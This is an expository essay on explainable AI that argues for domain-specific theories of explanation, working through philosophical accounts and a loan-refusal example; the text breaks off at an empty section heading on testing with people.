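# Domain-specific theories of explanation for AI: which explanations suit which application and which people

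## What the proposal says

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods to help people understand AI systems and their outputs. The proposal is to build a separate theory of explanation for each domain, meaning a field of application with shared tasks, knowledge and norms, such as consumer credit or intensive care. Each theory starts from what people in the domain ought to be able to infer and do, which determines the explanations they need. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of a scoring model may have to tell the applicant why, while a doctor who reads a computer's prognosis has to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers have often looked instead for one standard of a good explanation that would serve in all such cases.

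People have wanted explanations from AI for nearly as long as AI has given advice. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a significant component for explaining its conclusions. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines on the ethics of AI and found principles of transparency, which cover explainability, in 73 of them. A year earlier, a committee of the British House of Lords had declared that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite both documents and observe that the field still has no agreed definition of explainability. The committee's phrase illustrates the problem, since it doesn't specify whom the explanation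 should satisfy or for what purpose.

### Opaque models and ways of explaining them

Some models need little explaining. A linear credit score multiplies each of a handful of inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a loan officer can easily calculate how another $200 of income would change the score. But many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles (combinations of many smaller models), acquire their internal settings by training on data and can use hundreds or thousands of variables. Nyrup and Robinson explain that the output of such a model may rise and fall as one input increases, so there may be no simple rule for whether raising that input makes a given decision more or less likely. Even an engineer with access to every number in the model may be unable to predict what it will do with a new case, or may need so long that automating the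 decision becomes pointless. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

The usual way to explain an opaque model is to leave it unchanged and run a second algorithm on it afterwards. One popular family of methods, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to an output. For a refused loan, the scores might be minus 12 points for income, minus 9 for existing debts and plus 3 for years in the present job. Two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, appear very often in the literature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near the case being explained and takes the scores from that linear model. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

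When the input is an image, the scores can be shown as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that counted most. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe a classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them happened to carry. A saliency map makes this easy to see because it highlights the watermark and not the horse. In their other example, a map highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old as the reason for the label "young adult", but the viewer cannot tell from the location alone whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile.

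A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to be different. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who receives a SHAP list of the hundred most important features. A single sentence telling the applicant that the system would have approved the loan with $200 more income would have been more useful. A weakness of counterfactuals is that several can be true of the same refusal. A bank might tell a woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan would together have changed the result, but not mention that being a man would have changed it too.

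Since the explaining algorithm is separate from the model, it can also get the model wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never uses it is unfaithful. Faithfulness alone does not determine which explanation to give, because any output has many faithful explanations, and the hundred-item list may be as faithful as the one-sentence counterfactual. Martens and colleagues conclude that the literature contains no clear account of a universally good explanation, and that which explanation is good depends on the goal, the stakeholder and the context.

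A stakeholder here is anyone who builds, uses, checks or is subject to an AI system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) divides stakeholders into four groups by what they know and what they want.

| Group | Examples | Knowledge of the domain | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
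| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use outputs to support decisions |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust decisions about them |

They then match counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects, and techniques that trace a network's internal circuits to developers. These pairings are design advice and do not come from experiments. They look sensible, though one person can belong to more than one group, such as a developer who takes part in an audit. The right explanation also depends on its purpose, even within a single group. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) deals with researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks, about as uniform an audience as XAI has. A researcher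 who wants to make crude interventions in a model may accept a different level of detail from one who wants guarantees about its performance.

The table puts the doctor and the banker in the same row. Both know their own field, know little about machine learning, and use outputs to make decisions. But the doctor has to work out very different things from a prognosis than the banker does from a credit score. A theory for one domain would address this difference, which a classification by role leaves out.

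### Three levels of theory

A general theory of explanation describes what makes an explanation good in every domain. One claim from this type of theory is that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, whatever the subject. The requirements of a single system are at the opposite extreme. For example, nurses using a particular alert on one ward might need to see the time of the last blood test next to the risk score. Such requirements can be exactly right for that ward without being useful to another hospital.

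A mid-level theory lies between the two. It describes which explanations serve which people for which purposes in one domain. A mid-level theory for intensive care, for example, would apply to doctors who receive computer prognoses there, regardless of who built the model or which hospital bought it. XAI has no established name for this level. The label is borrowed from social science, where the idea has a long history and some determined opponents.

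The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea popular in the 1940s. *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (Merton, 1949) places such theories between the small working hypotheses of daily research and the attempt to explain all social behaviour with one unified theory. One of his examples is relative deprivation, the idea that people judge their own situation against that of others they regard as comparable. The theory predicts that families with serious losses in a disaster may feel less deprived than families with small ones if their neighbours have lost even more, whereas common sense suggests that feelings of deprivation increase with the loss. Studies of disasters supported the theory's prediction. The sense of being better off than others rose with the size of the loss and fell only in the group that had lost most. The theory is specific enough for evidence to disprove it, and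 it applies to much besides disasters.

Merton thought it was too early to search for a total system. Physics had centuries of accumulated work behind it and still consisted of special theories that physicists hoped to unify one day, while sociology, he wrote, had perhaps "not yet found its Kepler". But he also wanted sociologists to keep consolidating their special theories into more general ones, because otherwise they risked ending up with hypotheses that contradicted one another. Theories of AI explanation face the same risk. If a theory for credit and a theory for sepsis used "understanding" in incompatible senses, the field would be no better organised than before.

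The philosopher Nancy Cartwright came to the subject from public policy. Governments had set up centres to find out "what works", mostly by collecting randomised trials, and then advised officials to adopt whatever had worked in the places studied. In *Middle-range theory*, Cartwright (2020) objects that a policy's success in some places is a poor guarantee of its success in a new one. She argues that officials need to know what works, for whom and where, and that trials alone cannot establish this. Pressing a lever, for example, has one result on a toaster and another on a toilet because the parts behind the lever differ. A policy's results likewise depend on the social and economic arrangements around it. Cartwright calls middle-range theories "generally the only game in town" for anyone who wants to explain, predict or manage such matters.

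Cartwright wrote about deworming programmes, reading courses and child protection, but her argument extends fairly easily to AI. A list of feature scores is a sort of intervention, and its effect depends on what the person receiving it already knows, which decisions are open to them, how much time they have and what the rules of their profession require. Development agencies have used the three levels in practice. Vigneri's *The science in the middle* describes how evaluators of aid programmes use middle-level theory to connect abstract theory with the theory of a single project, and to explain why similar programmes have different outcomes in different settings.

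Esser (2026), in *Theories of Middle Range*, discusses an objection to starting with middle-range theories that the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp raised in 1970. Opp argued that researchers should attempt a general explanation straight away and replace it if it fails, because provisional theories of limited scope only slow them down. In Esser's view, there are no general laws about social structures, so the general law in any sociological explanation has to concern how individuals act. The counterpart for XAI would be a law about how people reason from what someone tells them. If researchers had a good law of that kind, domain theories would be an unnecessary step. Whether such a law exists is an empirical question that depends largely on whether the explanations that help a loan officer also help a doctor.

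### Explanatory Pragmatism

Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson worked out the philosophical basis for starting from people and purposes. Their framework, Explanatory Pragmatism, combines two ideas in the philosophy of science.

One idea in the proposal is that explanation is a form of communication. The verb "explain" takes several sorts of subject. A cold explains a sore throat, the germ theory explains infections, and a doctor explains how a vaccine works. Philosophers disagree about which use is basic, and Nyrup and Robinson side with those who think it is the last, in which a person explains something. For them, an explanation is an act in which an explainer conveys information to an audience so that the audience gains some relevant understanding. An explanation is good if it would produce that understanding in listeners who paid attention and made an effort. People also use explanations to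 mislead or manipulate, but this works only because explanations normally serve understanding, much as lies work only because people generally assume that speakers mean to tell the truth.

This view does not restrict what an explanation must contain. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate this with the cheetah, which can run at up to 120 kilometres an hour. A physiologist can explain its speed by its muscles and build, an ecologist by the fast prey it hunts, and an evolutionary biologist by the series of species it descends from. All three explanations are valid, and the best one depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

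The other idea is that understanding depends on the ability to draw relevant inferences. A person may learn from a textbook that hard disks store programmes and that overheating damages components. If that person cannot infer that "the computer stopped because the disk broke", or that somebody should look for sources of heat, most of us would hesitate to say that they understand computers. Which inferences are relevant depends on the purpose. When Mo says he understands his fridge, he means that he can use it to keep food fresh. When the fridge breaks, he says he does not understand it and wishes Jill were there. He has not forgotten anything, but his purpose has changed from storing food to repairing a machine, so he needs to draw different inferences.

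Together the two ideas yield a definition of explainability with four variables. In slightly simplified wording:

> A phenomenon *P* is explainable by an explainer *S* to an audience *A* in a context *C* to the extent that *S* can give *A* information that lets *A* draw the inferences about *P* that the purposes salient in *C* require.

*P* may be a whole model, a larger system or a single prediction. *S* may be a person, a person with an XAI tool, or a program that generates explanations on its own. *C* is the conversation in which somebody makes or assesses a claim about explainability, and it fixes the purposes. Explainability on this definition comes in degrees, but the degree is undefined without an audience and a purpose. Similarly, whether something is "big" depends on the standard of comparison, since eighteen centimetres is big for an insect and tiny for a human being. Once the standard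 is clear, size is an objective matter. Nyrup and Robinson hold that the same is true of explanations, because it is a matter of fact whether the audience can draw the inferences after receiving one.

To apply the definition they propose a short series of questions:

1. To whom does the system need to be explainable, and why?
2. Which inferences does this audience have to draw to achieve that purpose?
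3. What information does it need in order to draw them competently?
4. Who is supposed to supply the information?

The order matters because the purpose and the inference determine which information is useful. Mo wants to keep his groceries fresh, so he needs to infer from the position of the fridge's dial how long the milk will last. The manufacturer can put the information he needs on a sticker inside the door. Jill is repairing the fridge and needs to infer from a symptom which part is faulty, so she needs a wiring diagram or a colleague who has repaired the same model. Someone who began with the information would have no basis for choosing between the sticker and the diagram. Much of XAI begins with the information, in that researchers develop a method that produces scores or maps and then look for users.

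When a system is hard to explain, simplifying it so that less needs explaining, or training the audience to draw the inferences, can work better than providing more information.

### What people want and what they should be able to do

Other writers also make explainability depend on audience and purpose. Besold and Uckelman proposed in 2018 that an explanation should satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing", meaning their desire to know. Tomsett and colleagues, and later Zednik, derive explanatory needs from the roles people play around a system, while *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) characterises XAI methods by their topic, stakeholders and instruments. Nyrup and Robinson note that Besold and Uckelman, Tomsett and Zednik start from the interests of the audience, or of a typical holder of its role, whereas their own Explanatory Pragmatism starts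 from the purposes of whoever is discussing the explanation, which the audience may not share. For example, when Mo says that Jill understands the fridge, he is right if she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to.

The distinction matters when what people want from an explanation differs from what they need. A rejected loan applicant may want only a polite letter that closes the matter. A consumer lawyer may hold that the applicant should be able to notice that the bank used the wrong income figure, and object. A letter can fully satisfy the applicant and still fail the lawyer's standard, and a customer satisfaction survey would not reveal the failure. A normative account is concerned with what people ought to be able to infer and do, rather than what they happen to want. Researchers can find out whether an explanation meets people's wants by asking how they liked it, but to find out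 whether it gives people an ability, they have to test whether people have it.

Explanatory Pragmatism does not specify which purposes an explanation should serve, so a critic might say that it counts too many things as good explanations. Nyrup and Robinson give a difficult example. An AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose that they believe in astrology, and that the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. Information about the position of the stars would then be a good explanation under the paper's definition.

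Nyrup and Robinson accept this consequence but try to make it less troubling. In nearly every real conversation about a patient, accuracy is also one of the purposes, and astrology doesn't serve it. Someone who insisted on the coherent story alone would face an ethical objection, since medical ethics widely recognises a duty to give patients truthful information about their condition. The disagreement would then be about how to treat a family, and Nyrup and Robinson think it better to discuss that openly than to hide it in a definition of "explanation". They also leave room for the view that a meaningful story should sometimes come before accuracy, for instance at the end of a terminal illness.

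The reply is good as far as it goes. It shows that a critic loses nothing by accepting the permissive definition, provided that somebody raises the neglected purpose. In practice, the people who commission an explanation usually choose its purpose, and a bank that wants fewer complaints can build something that counts as explainable relative to that end. The framework makes the choice easier to see, but criticising that choice requires a reason why applicants should be able to do more. Nyrup and Robinson say that such reasons have to come from independent normative argument, as do decisions about trade-offs between conflicting purposes.

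### From the framework to the domain

Explanatory Pragmatism is itself a general theory. Its definition covers fridges, traffic forecasts and brain scans, and does not include domain as a variable. By design, it leaves open who the audience is in intensive care, what that audience has to infer, and which facts would help. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that nobody can solve the problem of explainability entirely in the abstract, and that no off-the-shelf method will yield adequate explanations for every system. They specify these details for one model, which predicts recovery from coma. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) have since revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, using research on AI literacy and human-computer interaction.

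A context can be as narrow as one conversation, so a mid-level theory for a whole domain is worth having only if the contexts within it are similar enough for an answer reached in one to hold in the next. There are reasons to expect this similarity. Doctors in the same specialty share training and knowledge, repeatedly face the same few decisions, and have the same legal and professional duties. Such duties also supply much of the missing "ought", since medicine has settled norms about what to tell patients, and laws address what a bank owes an applicant. But even within a single hospital, researchers, administrators, nurses and relatives have widely different purposes. A theory for one domain will therefore be more like a set of answers than a single rule, with one answer for each combination of audience and purpose that regularly occurs there.

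Longo and eighteen co-authors, a separate group from Nyrup and Robinson, make a similar recommendation from the technical side in a 2023 manifesto that sets out 27 open problems for XAI. One is how to adjust explanations to different domains. The manifesto compares a self-driving car with a system that supports clinical decisions. For the car, passenger details matter little and complying with regulation is paramount. In the clinic, the patient's details are crucial and regulation does not directly prescribe the decision. A compact, precise explanation that applied everywhere would have to omit most of what makes it useful in either setting. Longo and colleagues therefore call for domain-specific explanation models that build in each field's knowledge, terminology and reasoning, and for guidelines to help developers choose an explanation strategy.

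The evidence for this proposal is expert opinion and one well-chosen comparison, and the manifesto acknowledges that nobody has fully explored how the domain influences explanation. It also lists stakeholders and goals as problems separate from domains, whereas Explanatory Pragmatism would treat all three together. Elsewhere it calls for measures of explanation quality that apply across studies, contexts and settings. This is compatible with domain-specific theories if the common measure can be something like whether the audience can now draw the inferences it needs, with each domain determining which inferences those are. The two are much harder to reconcile if the common measure is a single score for the explanation itself.

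## General theories of explanation and what they leave open

A single score for explanations would make sense if good explanations had the same features everywhere. Philosophers of science looked for such features for much of the twentieth century. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made the best-known attempt in 1948, now called the covering-law theory. On this theory, an explanation is an argument whose true premises logically imply that the event happened. At least one premise is a law of nature, and the others describe the circumstances. For example, a copper rod grew longer because it was heated and copper always expands when heated. Hempel thought explanations in history also had to rely on laws.

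A flagpole and its shadow show that Hempel's conditions are not sufficient for an explanation. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. But we can also use the same law and angle to derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. This second derivation meets Hempel's conditions too, yet it doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall.

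Later theories have mostly been less ambitious. Díez, Khalifa and Leuridan, in *General Theories of Explanation*, describe how philosophers narrowed their theories to science alone, then to one kind of explanation, such as causal explanation, and often to one kind within a single discipline, such as neuroscience. A causal theory easily handles the flagpole example, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. But it can't account for how mathematicians explain theorems, because those explanations don't mention causes.

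### Generalism, moderation and scepticism

In 2010 the philosopher Bernhard Nickel argued against this retreat. He defended generalism, the view that some substantive constraints on explanation hold in every domain, including science, mathematics and ethics. A substantive constraint is one that a "because" statement can violate even when both of its halves are true. For example, "Ronald Reagan died because John Hinckley shot him" is false, although Hinckley did shoot Reagan and Reagan did die.

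Generalism has two rivals. Moderation is the view that each domain has its own substantive constraints on explanation, which other domains do not share. Scepticism is the view that no such constraints exist, even within a single domain. A sceptic can agree that biologists nearly always want causes, but will attribute this to their interest in prediction and control rather than to the nature of explanation.

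Nickel argues for generalism by elimination, without identifying the constraint that all domains share. He claims that one of the three views must be true and that scepticism and moderation are both false. His arguments against those two views depend on a principle about contrasts. Someone who asks why Sue knocked on the door usually means why she knocked rather than not knocking. According to the principle, once people have settled the contrast, they have also settled what makes a fact relevant to the answer.

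Nickel answers the sceptic with the example of a metal conductor that warped. One person says it warped because a strong current went through it, and another says it warped because it was in the Earth's magnetic field. Different audiences prefer different answers, which the sceptic takes as a sign that relevance changes with the audience. Nickel replies that we can assert both answers in one sentence, so both must have been true for both audiences, and one was merely more useful to mention. Díez and colleagues object that this begs the question, because two audiences can agree that a statement is true while understanding "because" differently. To rule this out, Nickel needs the principle about contrasts, which the sceptic denies.

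He returns to the example of Sue to argue against moderation. Sue knocked because she wanted to go inside, and also because it would have been rude not to. The first explanation belongs to psychology and the second to ethics or social norms, but both address the same contrast, so the principle requires them to share a standard of relevance. Díez and colleagues answer that the second explanation is false if Sue didn't know or care that not knocking was rude. If we add that she knew and cared, it becomes another explanation from her beliefs and desires, so both explanations belong to psychology.

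Their other objection matters more for AI. Moderation can mean that no constraint is common to all domains, or that no constraint is common to any two. The second claim is much stronger, and a single constraint shared by two domains refutes it. Sue's case at best refutes this stronger claim, by showing that psychology and ethics share a constraint. A moderate can accept that and still deny that physics shares it. Likewise, physics and mathematics might both value explanations that unify many facts, while ethics does not. Nickel needs to refute the first, weaker claim, and his examples do not count against it.

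The proposal to build theories of AI explanation domain by domain depends only on the weaker claim. If credit and medicine share half their requirements, their theories will overlap, which is consistent with the proposal. Some requirements could even apply in every domain. If explanations always had to be faithful, for instance, someone would still have to choose among the many faithful explanations of an output. Domain theories would be unnecessary only if general constraints were strong enough to determine that choice.

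Díez and colleagues conclude only that nobody has given a good reason to believe in generalism, and they have in mind domains as different as physics and ethics. Credit scoring and intensive care are much more alike. In each, a computer program turns inputs into outputs, so one causal account might cover both. Several general accounts of AI explanation attempt something like this, and a single case is enough to compare them.

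### What the refusal depended on

Suppose that Rosa applies for a loan and the bank's model refuses it. She earns $2,500 a month, pays $900 a month on existing debts (36 per cent of her income) and has been in her job for two years. For applicants with at least a year in their present job, the model's decisions almost exactly match a simple rule of refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 30 per cent of income.

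According to James Woodward's manipulationist account, a leading causal theory in the philosophy of science, an explanation enables people to answer "what if things had been different?" questions by showing how the outcome would change if somebody changed something else. It needs a generalisation that links changes in one variable to changes in another, and the first variable's actual value. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, and must correctly give the actual outcome for the actual value and a different outcome for some other value.

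The 30 per cent rule, together with Rosa's 36 per cent, passes this test. A counterfactual on its own, such as "with $500 more income you would have got the loan", covers only one what-if case and contains no generalisation, so Rosa cannot tell from it that paying $150 less on her debts would have worked equally well. Feature scores do worse, because they show that her debts counted against her but not what any change would have done. They are still useful for other things, such as exposing the watermark in the horse photographs.

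An explanation of a model's output has to follow the order of causes inside the model, which can be the reverse of their order in the world. For example, financial trouble leads people to apply to many lenders, but a model may use the number of recent applications as one input to its estimate of financial trouble.

The account also counts one explanation as deeper than another if it correctly answers more what-if questions. A rule about the ratio of debt payments to income is deeper than a rule about people who pay exactly $900 of a $2,500 income towards debt. A generalisation that holds for several lenders' models is deeper than one that holds for a single model, as long as it stays accurate. But an explanation can be too abstract. "The model refuses people with something unfavourable on file" covers every refusal but is no use to Rosa, because it lumps her debts together with factors that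 played no part in her case.

For Rosa, then, the manipulationist account settles the form of the answer but not which what-if questions it should cover. She wants to know about debts and income, while a regulator may want to know what would have happened if she had been ten years older or born abroad. A simple count gives all these questions the same weight. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, likewise observe that this tradition leaves open which what-if questions matter most and how an explainer should help people answer them.

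### Who is asking

One way to choose among the questions is by the roles people play. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine learning system and use a loan application as one of their scenarios. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches these roles to the types of question that the neuroscientist David Marr used to study vision: what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in the physical machinery it does it. For Zednik, a "why" question is about the world outside the system. In the loan case, the answer relates the model's variables to real incomes, debts and risks, so most people who want an explanation don't need to look inside the black box.

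| Role | In the loan case | Question | Example of what the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | What? | The format in which to enter a date of birth |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides | Why? | That an output of 0.794 means a high risk |
| Decision-subject | Rosa | Why? | Which factors led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicant whose records trained the model | Why? | Which personal information the system represents |
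| Examiner | Regulator | Why? | Whether the model associates a foreign birthplace with risk |
| Creator | Software or hardware engineer | How? Where? | Which internal categories affect the score, and which components process them |

The scheme explains why a diagram of the model's internal categories would help an engineer and be no use to Rosa. But it assigns the same question, "Why?", to four of the six roles, including Rosa's and the regulator's. Rosa needs facts about her own file, while the regulator has to compare thousands of files, and somebody who knows lending has to supply that distinction.

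Assigning the roles also takes knowledge of the domain. In the loan scenario, Tomsett and colleagues treat senior employees as the executors, because they set the rules that counter staff only pass on. In their medical scenario, they could not agree on who the executor was. The doctor acts on the system's advice and answers for the treatment, but the patient usually has the final say, or a parent may if the patient is a child. They also point out that people in different roles can have conflicting goals. Listing the roles doesn't determine whose goal should prevail. For example, a loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system.

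*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for being too coarse, treating roles as fairly static, and conflating expertise with need. For example, an auditor who knows little about machine learning may still want to inspect individual cases and features, which these schemes tend to reserve for developers.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies the explanations themselves, and adds a social level to Marr's scheme. The result is four types, each with its own standard of success. In Rosa's case they might look like this:

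- A diagnostic explanation identifies what inside the model produced this refusal, for example with feature scores.
- An expectation explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as a guarantee that a higher income never makes a refusal more likely.
- An explication makes the result understandable to a particular person, here Rosa.
- A role explanation justifies the use of the model in its setting, including who can overrule it.

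Success at one type of explanation does not guarantee success at another. Yao uses the analogy of a wrong prescription. It matters whether a doctor wrote it, but knowing this does not reveal whether the doctor misread a test. The types also depend on one another. A sentence that Rosa understands perfectly is a bad explication if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Yao recommends the name "AI Model Diagnostics" for methods that reveal only what happens inside a model, and likens them to an aircraft's flight recorder, whose data are just the first step towards an accident report.

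This makes things clearer, since a bank can no longer present feature scores as an answer to whether it should use the model at all. However, a role explanation is judged by what society expects of whoever makes such decisions, and Yao acknowledges that these expectations are rarely explicit. Yao also cites Langer and colleagues, who sort stakeholders by what they seek: users want usability and trust, developers want verification and performance, affected parties want fairness, deployers want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want trustworthiness and accountability. But fairness in lending differs from fairness in allocating hospital beds, so a designer needs more guidance than the word "fairness" provides.

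### What the explanation is for

One person in one role can need different explanations. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver Buchholz imagines a loan applicant interested in machine learning who asks both why the bank turned her down and how the system works inside. Her role cannot determine which explanation she needs, so Buchholz separates the topic of an explanation, its stakeholder, its goal and the instrument that produces it. The first three determine the instrument through a principle of rationality, under which people ought to adopt certain means to an end if and only if those means further it.

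Whether a counterfactual about income helps Rosa depends on her goal. If she wants to contest the refusal, it may be what she needs. It might reveal that somebody had swapped two digits of her salary, a mistake that Buchholz uses in another example. If she wants to succeed next time, the same counterfactual can mislead her, because it describes the model rather than the world she has to act in. If she finds a new job that pays $3,000 a month, her debt payments fall to 30 per cent of her income. But because she has only just started the job, the simple rule no longer covers her, and the model may refuse her again.

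Buchholz concludes that all of XAI shares one structure, which is true in the sense that the same four questions apply everywhere. But only evidence can establish which instruments further which ends, and the principle does not rank the ends when they conflict. Showing Rosa the files of similar applicants who got their loans might well further her understanding, and the principle would then imply that the bank ought to show them, even though this would violate those applicants' privacy. In a footnote, Buchholz treats such obstacles as cases in which people cannot adopt an instrument that they ought, in principle, to adopt. A lender would more naturally say that it ought not to show her the files, because privacy is one of the norms of its business.

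Harding and her co-authors make the link between explanations and goals precise. Like Nyrup and Robinson, and like *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) before them, they treat an explanation as part of a conversation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, turn the conversation into a mathematical model. The listener starts with probabilities for the various ways in which the causes might be arranged. A "because" statement removes the arrangements in which it would be false, and the listener then chooses an action. A helpful speaker anticipates this and picks the statement that will lead to the best result, allowing for the effort of producing and understanding it. A sophisticated listener also learns something from the fact that the speaker chose this statement over others. The goodness of a message *m* is the improvement in the listener's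 results:

> Goodness(*m*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) R(*a*) − Σ π₀(*a*) R(*a*)

Both sums run over the actions *a* available to the listener. R(*a*) is the payoff of action *a* in the true state of the world, π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener chooses it after hearing *m*, and π₀(*a*) is the probability without the message.

For a $100 fee, Rosa can pay off a credit card early, which would cut her monthly payments by $150, to exactly 30 per cent of her income. The loan is worth $600 to her. Before she hears from the bank, she thinks paying off the card has a 10 per cent chance of getting her the loan. Her expected gain is 0.1 × $600 − $100, or minus $40, so she does nothing. If the bank tells her that her debt payments are $150 too high, she pays off the card and ends up $500 better off, so the goodness of the message is 500. If the bank instead tells her that her income is $500 too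 low, which is equally true, she can do nothing about it, so the goodness is zero.

The model thus explains why one true cause can be worth citing and another not. It keeps one general constraint, that a "because" statement must name an actual cause. Harding and colleagues defend this constraint with an old example. Someone who knows little biology may be less surprised that a man isn't pregnant after learning that he takes birth control pills, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

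The calculation needs a list of Rosa's possible actions and their payoffs. When a speaker doesn't know the listener's decision, Harding and colleagues substitute what they call a manipulation game, in which the listener picks one variable to change and scores if the change would reverse the outcome. This reproduces some findings from psychology, such as people's tendency to cite the more unusual of two causes when an outcome needed both. The game suits loan decisions poorly because it treats every variable as open to change, and Rosa cannot change her age. The model also assumes that the speaker wants to help, but not every bank does. Because the payoffs represent what Rosa wants, a polite letter that closes the matter could score well.

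### What general standards are good for

Díez and colleagues end by asking what anyone would gain from constraints on explanation that hold in all domains. They doubt that such constraints would help a scientist find causes or a mathematician construct a proof. Generalists have a better answer to that question in AI than these doubts suggest.

If lenders alone decided what counts as an explanation in lending, they could settle on a list of vague reasons and defend it as standard practice. Critics need a standard that doesn't come from the industry. The manipulationist test is one, because it depends on whether a statement correctly tells Rosa how a change would have altered the result, whatever banks usually do. Shared standards also let different fields reuse methods. LIME works with many kinds of model, so a hospital and a bank can run the same software, and each can learn from faults the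 other finds. Finally, testing the proposal to develop theories of explanation domain by domain requires a common measure of how much an explanation helps.

In *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, Wayne defends constrained contextualism, a position meant to keep such standards while letting disciplines differ. It lies between the views of Woodward, for whom a fully specified question has only one correct explanation, and Bas van Fraassen, who places no restrictions on what can count as relevant. Wayne argues that whether something explains can depend partly on how well it serves a discipline's other aims, such as prediction, intervention or understanding. For example, Archimedes' principle states that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid the object displaces. Wayne holds that the principle explains in hydrodynamics because people can use it to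 work out what would happen if they changed something, which serves the field's aim of controlling such systems.

Three constraints are supposed to stop this position from allowing any explanation at all. The aims must be established epistemic aims of science, those concerning knowledge and understanding. The explanation must be consistent with the relevant theory and its evidence. Its content must also demonstrably serve the aim, and not merely be declared to do so by a community. Angela Potochnik has objected that scientific aims usually conflict. For example, a model that explains well because it leaves out detail may predict badly for the same reason. Wayne replies that how often aims conflict is an empirical question, and limits the position to cases where they align.

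Wayne writes about physics, but two of the constraints carry over to Rosa's loan. Consistency with theory becomes faithfulness to the model, and the demand for a demonstrable connection becomes a test of whether applicants can do what the explanation was meant to make possible. The restriction to epistemic aims fits badly because Rosa's aims are also practical. She wants to understand the refusal so that she can correct a mistake or borrow on her next attempt. A theory of explanation for lending has to include and justify such aims, which requires an argument about what lenders owe the people they turn down.

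## How a theory for one domain is built

The argument about what lenders owe applicants comes first, because the rest of a theory of lending depends on it. Theories for other domains start in the same way. Nyrup and Robinson's four questions cover the middle of the construction, from the audience to the explainer. A complete theory also needs a justification of its purposes beforehand and tests with real people afterwards. Its builders have to:

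1. fix the purposes that explanations in the domain should serve, and justify them;
2. list the decisions open to each stakeholder;
3. work out which inferences those decisions need;
4. work out which information those inferences need;
5. choose the form of the explanation and who gives it;
6. test it on the real task;
7. revise it.

Suppose a card company's model flags suspicious payments, and a reviewer has a few minutes to block or release each one.

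### Purposes and decisions

The company wants to lose less money to fraud. A cardholder whose payment it blocks may want to prove that the payment was genuine, and an auditor may want to check whether the model flags some groups of customers more often than it should. The theory's builders need a reason for including each of these purposes. Where laws, contracts and professional codes don't provide one, the builders have to argue from the harm people would suffer if the purpose were left out.

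Purposes can conflict. Full reasons for a flag would help an honest cardholder contest it, but they would also help thieves. A theory might resolve this by recommending full reasons for reviewers and auditors, and a quick way for cardholders to confirm a payment.

Even a well-justified purpose, such as "helping reviewers understand the model", can be too vague to design from. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) replace such phrases with a decision problem, which lists the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff from each action in each state. The reviewer's actions are blocking and releasing, and the states are fraud and no fraud. Hullman and her co-authors want anyone who proposes a new method to name the task and describe how people would use the explanation in it.

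Writing down the decision problem often exposes a choice about what to score. For example, if a developer studies pictures of the concepts a model has learned, researchers could score how many distinct concepts the developer identifies or how much the developer then improves the model. Hullman and colleagues accept both measures but find the second more convincing evidence that the pictures are useful.

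The payoffs also need to be justified. In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy. The payoff is 0 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, minus 100 for a biopsy on a patient who doesn't, and minus 10 for no biopsy, whether or not the patient has the disease. With these numbers, the doctor should perform the biopsy only if the disease is more than 90 per cent likely. Few cancer specialists would agree with that threshold, or that leaving a sick patient alone is no worse than leaving a healthy one alone. The numbers are meant to illustrate the notation, but a theory of explanation for cancer care would have to get its payoffs from doctors and patients and defend them.

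### Finding out what people do

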